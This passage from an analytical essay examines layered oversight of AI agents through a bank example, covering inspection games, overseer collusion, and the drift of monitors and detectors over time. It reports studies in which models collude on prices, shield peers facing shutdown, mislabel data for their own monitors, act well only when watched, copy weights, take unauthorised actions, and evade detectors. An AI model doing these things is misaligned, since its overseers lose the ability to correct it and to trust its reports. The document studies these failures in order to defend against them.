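All these results depend on payoffs that nobody can read off a trained model. Suppose the bank inspects 11% of tasks because it believes a violation is worth 1 to its agent, when it is worth 2. A violation then earns the agent 0.89 × 2 − 0.11 × 9 = 0.79 on average, so the agent does best by cheating every time. The bank's loss rises from 0.11 per task to about 44.6. Inspecting 25% of tasks would have deterred the agent for any gain below 3 and kept the bank's loss to 0.25 per task. A designer who relies on deterrence should therefore set the inspection rate well above the calculated minimum.

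Deterrence also fails when a single successful violation is worth enough to the agent. If a violation gains 1,000 and the penalty is still 9, the bank has to inspect more than 99% of tasks to deter it. Spending caps help by limiting what the agent can gain, which makes each inspection a stronger deterrent.

It is also unclear what an AI model loses when an inspector catches it. A low reward changes the model during training, but its weights usually stay fixed after release. An inspection then affects its behaviour only if the model has learned to avoid detection or somebody retrains it. Kenton and colleagues offer some encouragement, because a solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction when correct answers earned more reward, though they call this a mild test. A harmful aim built in by earlier training might be harder to remove, as it was in Hubinger and colleagues'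 experiments with hidden triggers.

Even with the right payoffs, training may settle in a bad equilibrium, such as playing and trusting, or cycle without settling. An equilibrium only rules out gains from changing strategy alone, so a group may still gain by acting together.

A participant may also change the rules. The inspection game assumes that participants cannot edit the audit log or lower the inspection rate, but an agent with administrator access can do both, and either makes the penalty irrelevant. The solver that posed as the judge did something similar through an ordinary text box. Incentives can protect the bank only while other layers, such as access controls and independent approval of rule changes, stop participants from changing the rules.

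The bank can test whether its agents respond to inspections. In a sandbox, it could train some copies under a 5% inspection rate and others under a 20% rate, then compare how often they break the rules. If both groups break them equally often, the bank should assume that inspections catch violations but don't deter them. Inspecting 11% of tasks would then stop 11% of violations.

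## Preventing collusion among AI overseers

Collusion means that overseers, or an overseer and the system it watches, act together against the purpose of the oversight. Overseers that would each lose by lying alone may still gain by lying together. Suppose a bank releases a payment only if two overseers approve it. When the payment is fraudulent, an overseer earns 1 if it rejects the payment and loses 10 if it approves but the other rejects. If both approve, the fraud succeeds and each gains 5.

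| | B rejects | B approves |
|---|---|---|
| A rejects | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B −10 |
| A approves | A −10, B 1 | A 5, B 5 |

Honesty is an equilibrium here, because if only one overseer starts approving frauds, it loses 11. But if both switch together, each gains 4, and either would then lose 4 by returning to honesty on its own. A designer therefore has to ask how overseers might come to switch together and what would prevent it.

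### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. Drexler restated the argument in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it around 1990. He lists six conditions that favour collusion and six that disrupt it, and claims that ordinary good engineering tends to produce the disruptive ones.

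| Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion | Ordinary reason to build it that way |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Several systems offer better proposals than one |
| Works even if some refuse to join | Fails unless everyone joins | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Proposers and critics compete |
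| Anyone can communicate with anyone | Information moves through few channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can hardly see | A fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives stable results |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Participants lack this shared knowledge | Training gives each system only what its task requires |

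His argument concerns systems that answer questions. A system that considers lying has to expect that a dissimilar system, rewarded for finding errors, will expose the lie. Untrusted systems can therefore give trustworthy answers when used together.

Having many overseers helps prevent collusion only if the plot needs all of them. Suppose each overseer has a 90% chance of joining a plot, independently of the others. If any overseer can block a payment, a plot among five succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a plot among 21 succeeds only 11% of the time. Under a majority vote, it succeeds 99% of the time with five overseers and almost always with 21. A reader of Drexler's 2022 version made a similar point about dictators, who keep their inner circles small because a plotter in a large circle can more easily find enough supporters for a coup. If the 21 overseers are copies of one model and all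 make the same decision, the plot succeeds 90% of the time under either rule.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, thinks such arrangements will fail against systems much smarter than their designers. In *AGI Ruin*, he predicts that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with people. If they could reason reliably about one another's code, they could verify one another's promises, which people could not do.

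In his example, one system designs a machine and another inspects it. The designer's secret goal is to make staples, and the inspector's is to make paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves the design. An inspector that can verify this commitment gains more by approving the design than by reporting it.

In a 2022 reply to Drexler, Yudkowsky gave a simpler version of the argument that does not depend on reading code. If 20 systems much smarter than their designer can all do better by cooperating, they may well find a way to cooperate that the designer never thought of. To prevent this, the designer would have to block every such way in advance.

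Yudkowsky also objected that systems that watch each other for deceit have to reason about minds, opponents and deception, which are dangerous subjects for an untrustworthy system to be good at. He would rather build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that ends the project if the system starts thinking about minds, though he does not expect that to go well either. His objection applies to many AI overseers, because an overseer that checks for fraud will miss cases if it cannot reason about deception. A payment cap avoids the objection because it works the same way whatever anyone intends.

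*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with different goals would unite against people even without verifying one another's code. One reader objected that such systems would also threaten each other, so those with some loyalty to people might form a coalition against the rest. Neither outcome seems certain enough to base an oversight design on.

Drexler answered that his opponents were claiming collusion would defeat every possible arrangement of many AI systems, so one workable arrangement would refute them, even if others fail. He cited Paul Christiano, one of the originators of AI debate, who had written in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion rests on many unstated assumptions. Yudkowsky accepted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would fail to cooperate. But he doubted that today's training methods would produce such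 a set, or that weaker systems that didn't collude could protect the world from stronger ones.

Drexler is right about the logic, but a bank has to choose a particular arrangement and needs to know whether it will work. He also makes the more practical point that checks between systems can supplement efforts to make each system trustworthy. Used this way, the checks are worth having even if a sufficiently capable group of systems could defeat them.

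### Copies of one model

Other readers objected to Drexler that two copies of a model have little reason to betray each other, particularly if each reasons that the other will decide as it does. Drexler replied that for some purposes a designer must treat all the copies as a single source of information, which is also the safe way to count them when their honest errors overlap. He added that relying on one trusted system is riskier still, because it means trusting a single copy unchecked.

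Some restrictions can work even on copies. If they cannot communicate, they cannot carry out a plan that depends on something only one of them has learned. Without a shared clock, they cannot easily time a joint action. An auditor can also rerun a saved copy many times with varied inputs, and so is more likely to catch a lie that depends on the circumstances.

Another researcher accepted Drexler's case for large, carefully designed groups but sided with Yudkowsky on debate, expecting that two players with few restrictions would become almost certain to collude as they became superintelligent. Drexler's list supports treating debate differently, since researchers usually test debate with two copies of one model that read each other's arguments. But only one side can win a debate, so the debaters gain by colluding only if they want something besides winning.

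### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

The best evidence that algorithms can act together without being told to comes from pricing. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two competing sellers that used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how the algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then slowly returned to high prices. The effect seems to occur in real markets too. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

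Language models can collude without special training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes how Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, and the agents could not communicate, yet prices rose above the competitive level under both. Prices were higher under the prompt that stressed long-run profit than under the one that pointed out the benefits of undercutting. When the researchers added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes and reran the market, its prices went up.

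Lee tested whether mixing models prevents this. Four inexpensive language models set prices for four firms over 200 rounds, without communicating and without knowing how demand worked. Each of 11 combinations ran 20 times. The table gives results for seven of them, using the measure

share of monopoly gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

| Firms in the market | Share of monopoly gain |
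|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT figure is negative because prices in most of those markets drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Overall, firms captured 31% of the monopoly gain in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one firm of each kind looks far more competitive, but Lee tested seven mixtures, and after correction for that many comparisons, this result could also be due to chance.

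Copies of the same model can coordinate before they have any information about each other. In the experiment, every Claude firm opened at exactly 2.50 and every Gemini firm at exactly 3.00, both well above the monopoly price of 2.05. Claude markets usually settled on one high price within 15 rounds.

Researchers disagree about what keeps such prices up. Calvano and colleagues argued that each algorithm punishes the other for undercutting. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated their simulation and confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible departure from these prices would have raised profit by 17.5% on average, and the algorithms had never tried it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), however, found punishment among newer algorithms. Where there was none, a firm could typically gain only hundredths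 of a percent by departing. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can emerge and last without punishment, so tests that look for punishment may miss them.

An auditor who searches overseers' records for threats or secret messages could likewise find nothing while frauds get through. Reading the models' stated reasoning is not enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets of two and three firms. The most collusive model openly reported its cooperative intent, but its account of how it set prices did not match what it did. The model whose account best matched its behavior also kept prices above the competitive level. A simple word search could mislead too. In Lee's experiment, words such as "collude" appeared in 34% of DeepSeek's notes and 21% of Claude's, though all-Claude markets were much more collusive than all-DeepSeek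 ones.

Pricing agents have instructions to maximise profit, and high prices help them do it. An overseer rewarded for catching fraud has less to gain from colluding, so these percentages do not predict how often overseers would collude. They do show that systems can act together without communicating.

### Whether models protect one another

Other experiments come closer to an overseer's job. In 2026, Potter and colleagues tested whether language models protect other AI agents from shutdown, a behavior they call peer preservation. In one scenario, a critic scores 20 answers from another agent, which the company will retire if it scores too low. The answers are so poor that an honest critic has to fail them. The researchers also varied how well the two had worked together in the past, from a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 down to 2.1.

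*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, ran five models 50 times in each condition. Critics favoured the other agent regardless of their past relationship with it, and did so more strongly when that relationship had been good. The size of the effect is less certain, because rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

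The replication then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the agent, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs. This should only partly reassure a bank, because a lenient overseer lets bad work through whether or not it is loyal to other AIs.

Training may change the form of this behaviour more than the amount. Over successive stages of one small open model's training, attempts to copy another agent's weights to safety fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. The total for all the behaviours measured hardly changed. A bank that tests for one kind of favouritism could therefore miss another.

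Agents seem more willing to protect themselves than each other. In *SurvAIval* (2026), agents labelled transcripts to train a detector of deception. They mislabelled 21% of deceptive transcripts when the detector would monitor the agent doing the labelling, and 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. A bank should therefore not let a model label the data for its own monitor. Some apparent loyalty may be concern for the task, since agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it removed an ordinary tool (64%) as when it removed the agent itself (51%).

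### What each countermeasure costs

The pricing experiments suggest that hiding overseers' decisions from one another matters as much as blocking their messages. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of earlier studies, reports that algorithms learned to compete when they could not see each other's prices. The European Commission applied a similar idea to container shipping companies that had been signalling price rises through public announcements, and made them stop publishing such plans (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*).

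The drawback is that overseers cannot pool evidence, so a fraud spread thinly over several accounts may look harmless to each of them. A separate program can recover some of the benefit of pooling by combining the account data before any overseer judges it. The bank also has to enforce the limits with access controls. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's internal agents built their own message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another.

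Withholding shared memory from overseers removes the record of past favours. The peer-preservation results support doing this, since critics were more lenient after a good working history, though they were somewhat lenient even after a bad one. However, overseers without memory cannot recognise a thief who returns with a slightly different trick. A bank can address this by giving them a file of past frauds that omits who approved what.

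Diverse training is expensive because the bank has to buy, test and maintain several models, some less accurate than its best. The evidence that it prevents collusion is weak. The 2021 review describes one algorithm exploiting a slower learner instead of colluding with it, but Lee found no reliable benefit from mixing language models. Lee also reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), where pairs of models chose how much to produce, pairs from different companies colluded about as much as identical ones. Diversity is still worth paying for to protect against shared honest errors. The bank would have to test its own mixture before claiming that diversity also prevents collusion.

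Rewards for reporting have worked well against human cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for the first AI agent to report a plot, with smaller benefits for later reports. They also propose separate agents whose only job is to expose collusion. These are still proposals, but experiments suggest that changing payoffs works better than issuing instructions. In Garra's simulations with DeepSeek-V3.1, a written warning lowered prices without eliminating collusion, while charging firms for the expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller worked best. *Institutional AI* likewise found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

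The size of the reward matters. In the example of the two overseers, suppose that rejecting a fraud the other has approved earns R instead of 1. If the two never meet again, any R above 5 makes betrayal worthwhile. But if there is a chance s after each fraud that they will judge another one together, a betrayer gives up later gains, and collusion can survive as long as

R ≤ (5 − s) / (1 − s).

When s is 50%, the reward has to exceed 9, and when s is 90%, it has to exceed 41. If the overseers can share their gains, a reward that large gives them a reason to have one approve a fraud on purpose so that the other can report it. Together they earn 41 − 10 = 31 this way, compared with 10 for letting the fraud through. Idowu and colleagues also warn that heavy penalties can discourage useful cooperation, and that a developer can escape an agent's bad record by releasing a slightly altered version.

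Separating the pair makes a larger reward unnecessary, because a reward of 6 is enough once s falls below 20%. That is the argument for rotating overseers, as regulators already do with staff to stop them growing too close to the companies they supervise. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, pairing Q-learning algorithms with unfamiliar partners cut coordination by 80%. But the researchers had stopped the algorithms from learning any further, and Lee's Claude firms settled on high prices within 15 rounds of first meeting. Weekly rotation would probably be too slow for overseers that judge hundreds of payments a day, and replacing an overseer with a copy of the same model would change nothing. Rotation would also require giving each overseer access to more of the bank's systems, so a compromised one could do more damage.

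The bank can test whether contact between its overseers is doing harm by planting 1,000 known frauds in the live system, where the overseers work side by side, and giving 1,000 similar frauds to isolated copies of the same overseers. If 45 get past both overseers in isolation and 90 do in the live system, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the bank should find out what the live overseers can see of each other. Equal results would not rule out collusion, because overseers that are copies of one model may act alike without contact, and overseers may recognise planted frauds and behave well only on those.

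## Keeping the balance as attackers and models change

A bank's layers of oversight can work well when it installs them and fail two years later. Thieves learn how to get past them, known flaws pile up, retraining changes the models, and the agents may improve faster than the checks on them. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

### What attackers learn from refusals

Suppose three layers in series each independently stop 99% of attempts. An attacker who tries variations blindly gets through about once in a million tries (0.01³). If the attacker can see which layer stopped each attempt, getting past the first takes 100 tries on average. The attacker can then keep what worked and start on the second, so getting past all three takes about 300 tries. A fourth layer would multiply the blind attacker's expected number of tries by 100, but would add only about 100 tries for an attacker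 who can see which layer stopped each attempt.

The value of extra layers therefore depends on how much an attacker learns from a refusal. If the bank explains that a payment failed because the recipient is not on an approved list, an honest customer can correct the mistake, but a thief learns which layer to attack next. The bank can instead give every refused payment the same short reply after the same wait, and explain the reason later to customers who prove their identity. The inconvenience to honest customers is part of the safety tax.

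Refusing is also not enough if an attacker can try again. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention, because an attacker has to get past a refusal only once but has to escape notice on every attempt.

Some arithmetic supports him. Let s be the chance that an attempt beats a layer, and d the chance that a refused attempt prompts an investigation that ends the attack for good. Then

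chance of beating one layer before an investigation = s / (s + (1 − s)d).

With s and d both at 1%, this is about 50%, so a thief who can work on the three layers one at a time has about a 13% chance of beating them all. If d is 5%, that chance falls to about 0.5%. If the thief can't tell which layer refused, the chance is one in 10,000 even when d is 1%. These figures hold only if a thief cannot return under another name, so detection depends on good identity checks.

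Attackers can also design around a fixed threshold. Kim and colleagues point out that using one to filter out corrupted training data encourages attackers to craft examples that fall just below it. Larger systems aren't necessarily harder to attack, either. The same paper cites research in which about 250 corrupted examples were enough to affect a model's initial training, even as the models and datasets grew.

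### When finding flaws outpaces fixing them

Testers and attackers will keep finding flaws in the bank's layers, and staff will keep fixing them. Suppose that a new flaws come to light each month and that staff fix a share b of the open ones. The number of open flaws, S, then changes by a − bS each month, and it stops changing when

S = a / b.

If a bank finds 20 new flaws a month and fixes a quarter of its open ones each month, its backlog settles at 80, whether it starts at zero or at 500. A better tool that doubles the number of flaws found each month also doubles the level at which the backlog settles, unless the bank speeds up its repairs too.

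The formula assumes that staff fix more flaws when more are open. If a team can fix only 15 a month, however many are waiting, its backlog will grow by five every month instead of levelling off.

Figures from 2026 show how far fixing software flaws can lag behind finding them. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Some of this software is open source, which means anyone can read the code, and volunteers often maintain it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 5,087 reports and 629 patches.

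The number of reported flaws without a known patch therefore rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those five and a half months, about 650 reports arrived each month and maintainers patched about 100, or 3.3% of the average number open. If reports kept arriving at that rate and maintainers kept patching 3.3% of open flaws each month, the backlog would level off at about 19,500, more than four times its November level. It would take about 21 months to get halfway there from the November level.

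This is only a rough projection, because the counts are uneven. About 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check and may include false alarms. Anthropic also lowered its totals in November after finding many duplicate reports (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gave a harsher assessment. It counted 11,813 new findings between early September and early November, but only 15 more marked as fixed, for a total of 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this with Anthropic's data and found that the 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in a public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Most of the new findings were also candidates that maintainers had not yet received and so could hardly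 have fixed. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Even so, both sets of figures show far more flaws found than fixed.

The delays begin before a report reaches a maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October, and people had reviewed about 6,000. By November there were 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. Review seems to have a fixed capacity rather than clear a steady share of the backlog, so the backlog may have no natural limit.

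Sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them avoids the delay of checking them first, but gives the maintainers more to review. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has published 34 such reports. VulnCheck says the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since late October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what its developers call an "avalanche".

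Finding a flaw does not create it, and an attacker with a similar model might have found it anyway, but finding it helps only once it is repaired. Barak makes this point about software in general, where finding flaws would help little without a ready system for delivering digitally signed patches. The bank should work out its own b before it buys a second tool for finding flaws in its overseers. If the backlog is already growing, the money would be better spent on repairs, starting with the flaws that could defeat several layers at once.

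### Corrections that weaken the detectors

Repairing a model is harder than repairing ordinary software, because the repair can teach the model to pass the test that revealed the fault without removing the fault itself. Anthropic's 2025 proposal *Putting up Bumpers* relies on repairing a model repeatedly.

Under the proposal, a developer trains a model and audits it at several points using many methods, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the likely cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes it and tries again. The loop ends when no warning signs remain, though monitoring after release can restart it. The process doesn't require any single detector to be reliable, because half a dozen good ones should be very hard to evade together.

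The plan relies on the hope that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which gets through is then very likely to be well aligned. The proposal acknowledges that this means largely giving up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". It justifies this by arguing that deeper understanding probably won't arrive in time.

Suppose half of all training runs produce a bad model, and the combined detectors miss 10% of the bad ones and never reject a good one. Of 1,000 runs, 500 good models and 50 bad ones pass, so about 9% of the models that pass are bad. If training weakens the detectors, that share rises.

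| Bad models the detectors miss | Bad models among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the detectors have become useless, and a pass means no more than knowing that half of all runs go wrong.

The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains how this can happen with an analogy. Someone offers a prize to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate one sentence. If the tester stops strangers in the street, those who pass probably speak French. If the tester puts the sentence on a poster first, people can look up the answer, so passing is very weak evidence that they speak French. Rewarding a model during training for passing a detector is like putting up the poster, since a small change may be enough to hide a fault without removing it. Discarding models that fail and starting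 again is more like stopping strangers, because training doesn't reward a bad model for passing.

But as one reader of the post pointed out, starting again works only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the developer's methods either always produce good models or always produce bad ones, with equal probability. A single failure then proves that the methods don't work, and any later pass is a mistake by the detectors. If the developer allows only one attempt, a model that passes has a 9% chance of being bad. With up to five attempts, a developer whose methods don't work will get a bad model past the detectors 41% of the time, and 29% of the models that pass will be bad. With up to 20 attempts, 47% of the models that pass will be bad.

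The bumpers proposal falls between the two approaches in the post. The developer keeps changing the training until the detectors stop giving warnings, but does not train on the detectors directly. The proposal acknowledges that every round selects slightly for models that evade the detectors. Nobody has measured how many rounds a developer can safely run, but the proposal suggests that an excellent and varied set of detectors might allow thousands without much damage, while a handful could be enough to cause failure with only two or three detectors.

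A developer should therefore count the rounds and treat a long run of failures as evidence against the method. The proposal recommends changing plans when the loop keeps failing in the same way, and adding new detectors late in the process. Keeping some detectors out of the loop also helps. A reply to the forum post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are worth using in training, but that a developer's ability to measure alignment depends on the measures it leaves out of training. A bank that adjusts its payments agent whenever a monitor flags a problem should have a second monitor whose verdicts never influence the adjustments.

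The proposal is meant for AI at roughly the level of human experts. The hope is that the loop will end, and that the resulting model will not have found a way around the detectors. Both are expected to become less likely once models reason much better than people. The further hope is that AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

### When AI outgrows its overseers

Oversight can also fall behind because there is more to oversee. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. If a bank checks all of its agents' work today, and that work quadruples every year while the bank's review capacity grows by 20%, the bank will check 30% of the work after one year and 9% after two. AI reviewers can add capacity, but a company may still leave it unused to save money.

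The agents may also become harder to check case by case. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having language models play four games. In each, a "Guard" tried to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) / 400)).

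A Guard whose rating in a game is 400 points below its opponent's wins about 9% of the time. But general ability does not translate equally into skill at every game, so researchers estimated how quickly each role improved as models became more capable. They then calculated the best results from a chain of oversight in which every step has to succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next after passing the check.

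| Game | Guard's task | Success across a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. In all four games, success generally fell further as the gap widened.

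These were simple games, and the Houdinis had been told to deceive, so the percentages are not estimates of real risk. The differences between the games are more useful. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained little. In the coding game, attackers gained more than defenders from extra ability, but mainly because their programs worked more often. Once a hidden fault worked, stronger models were no better at getting it past the Guard. Designers should look for checks that become easier as overseers improve and that give little advantage to a more capable opponent.

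Some failures of oversight have nothing to do with capability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a task where a 20-line program could achieve the best possible score. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short, and the more capable ones did no better, although nine models are too few to rule out a modest link between capability and performance. Adding one sentence that told the models what to compare raised their scores to between 99.7% and 100%. A bank should therefore check a weak monitor's instructions before blaming its failures on the agent's superior intelligence.

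The overall trend is still unfavourable. Drawing on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute runs on leading models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. A bank that changes models should therefore retest its monitors rather than assume that last year's results still apply.

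### Many AIs that restrain one another

If people cannot keep up, perhaps AI systems can keep one another in check. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* models a group of AIs that differ in capability, each with some chance of going out of control. The others can stop a rogue if their combined capability, after two adjustments, exceeds the rogue's. One adjustment reflects the difficulty of working together. With M equally capable AIs and a cooperation cost c between 0 and 1,

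combined capability = a × M^(1 − c) × the capability of one.

The other adjustment, a, is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. Suppose c is 0.5 and a is 0.37, the middle of the range the post considers likely. Nine AIs would have 1.1 times the capability of one, barely enough to stop a rogue as capable as any one of them, while 199 would have 5.2 times. If the AIs cannot cooperate at all, only the most capable one matters, so adding more does not help, and it does harm if more capable AIs are also more likely to go rogue.

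The post then runs the model with a range of assumptions and an average 5% chance that any given AI goes rogue. Early on, when the AIs are fairly similar, the chance that one escapes control is at most 15% with ten AIs and at most 1% with 200, each with 95% confidence. Later the risk is much higher, and even with 200 AIs it is quite likely to be above 10%.

The change comes from compound growth. If each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, AIs that have had a few more improvements pull far ahead. An AI one standard deviation above the middle of the group is 2.7 times as capable as a typical one in the early scenario, and about 24 times as capable in the later one. The post's numbers come from assumptions rather than data, and it leaves out the possibility of several rogues working together. But it does suggest that a designer should watch how far the strongest system is ahead of the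 rest.

Barak is more optimistic. He argues that people can survive even a misaligned superintelligence, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea, for example, might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. As a first approximation, he measures power in computing resources, which can serve attackers, defenders or neutral purposes. As long as defenders have much more than attackers, he expects them to keep order, much as police forces and armies do now. He therefore wants a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to go to safety.

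This is a good answer to the claim that one misaligned superintelligence must mean disaster, but only if the balance lasts. If defenders start with ten times the attackers' resources, and the defenders' resources grow by 30% a year while the attackers' grow by 50%, the lead disappears in about 16 years. Some attacks may also take far fewer resources than the defence against them. Barak accepts that the safe ratio could change, but doubts that attackers' advantage can grow without limit and thinks very large attacks become disproportionately hard. A reader replied that the number of people one malicious person can kill has risen throughout history. The argument also depends on the defenders' AI systems being loyal and not colluding with the attackers', so checks that would establish this are still needed.

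### Why the contest may never settle

Two opponents that keep learning from each other may never settle into stable strategies, even when both sides grow equally fast. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for each to choose at random with equal odds.

Suppose a clerk can check one of two equally valuable accounts, A or B, and a thief can raid one. The clerk wins if both choose the same account. Each day, both make the choice that would have beaten the other's choice the day before.

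| Day | Clerk checks | Thief raids | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Clerk |
| 2 | A | B | Thief |
| 3 | B | B | Clerk |
| 4 | B | A | Thief |
| 5 | A | A | Clerk |

Day 5 repeats day 1, and the cycle continues forever. The inspection game has a similar circular pull.

Learning more gradually doesn't remove the cycle. Let x be how far the clerk's chance of choosing A lies above 50%, and let y be the same for the thief. If each side shifts its odds a little towards whatever would do better against the other,

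new x = x + ky, new y = y − kx,

where k is the speed of learning. Each round multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from the equilibrium, by 1 + k². The players therefore circle the equilibrium and drift slowly away from it. With k = 0.1, a full circle takes about 63 rounds and leaves them 37% further out. With k = 0.01, it takes about 628 rounds and leaves them 3% further out. Slower updates make the drift much smaller, but they never bring the players to the centre.

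*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves a related result for a broad family of learning rules in which players adjust their strategies continuously. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, and the equilibrium requires both to randomize among all their options, the players keep returning close to their earlier strategies and do not converge.

Averaging helps more. Over the four-day cycle, the clerk checks each account half the time, which matches the equilibrium. If the clerk chose at random among all past days' choices instead of reacting to the latest one, the thief would have no pattern to exploit. Slowing down without randomising makes things worse, because a clerk who checks account A for a whole month gives a faster thief a month of unchecked access to account B.

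The guarantee for averages weakens when the game changes. Suppose account A is worth more at the end of each month, when it holds the payroll. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that in games that change in a repeating pattern, average strategies can fail to reach the equilibrium. In the two-player version, average payoffs still approach the average of the equilibrium payoffs. New models and new kinds of fraud don't appear in a repeating pattern, so a bank cannot count on even this result for payoffs.

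Even if the bank's checking strategy is right on average, one bad day can also ruin the bank. A thief who empties an account on day 2 has no reason to come back on day 3 and lose, so later gains may never offset the loss. The bank therefore still needs spending caps and holds.

### What "stable" could mean

Calling a layered system stable can mean that it does not drift. The bank can test this by planting similar frauds every month and recording what share its layers catch, how long its holds last, and how large its backlog is. A steady catch rate is reassuring, but managers may still be gradually reducing buffers that the planted frauds don't test.

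Stability could also mean recovery after a shock. Suppose a new attack reveals 100 extra flaws in the bank's systems. If staff fix a quarter of the open flaws each month, about 32 of the extra 100 remain after four months. At the 3.3% rate from the Glasswing figures, about 87 remain. A team whose fixed capacity only matches the normal flow of new flaws never clears the extra 100, even though its backlog was steady before the shock. The bank can rehearse recovery by switching off one layer in a test environment and timing how long staff take to notice and restore it.

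The remaining kind of stability is bounded loss, where the system may drift or cycle but the damage stays below a known limit. The clerk and the thief can keep adapting to each other forever without ruining the bank if no account ever holds more than the bank can afford to lose. When the possible loss is money, payment limits usually make this the easiest kind of stability to achieve.

Some losses have no such limit. Engels and colleagues consider a case where oversight faces a test at regular intervals, and one failure means losing control permanently. If each test has a probability p of failure, then

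time until the chance of having kept control falls to half = interval × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

If a new generation of models arrives every six months and each has a 1% chance of causing such a failure, that time is about 34 years. At 5%, it is less than seven. Even though the risk per generation stays constant, failure becomes almost certain over enough generations. To keep the total risk bounded, each generation has to be safer than the one before. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every time, the total stays below 2% however many generations follow.

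## Judging whether a layered system is safe enough

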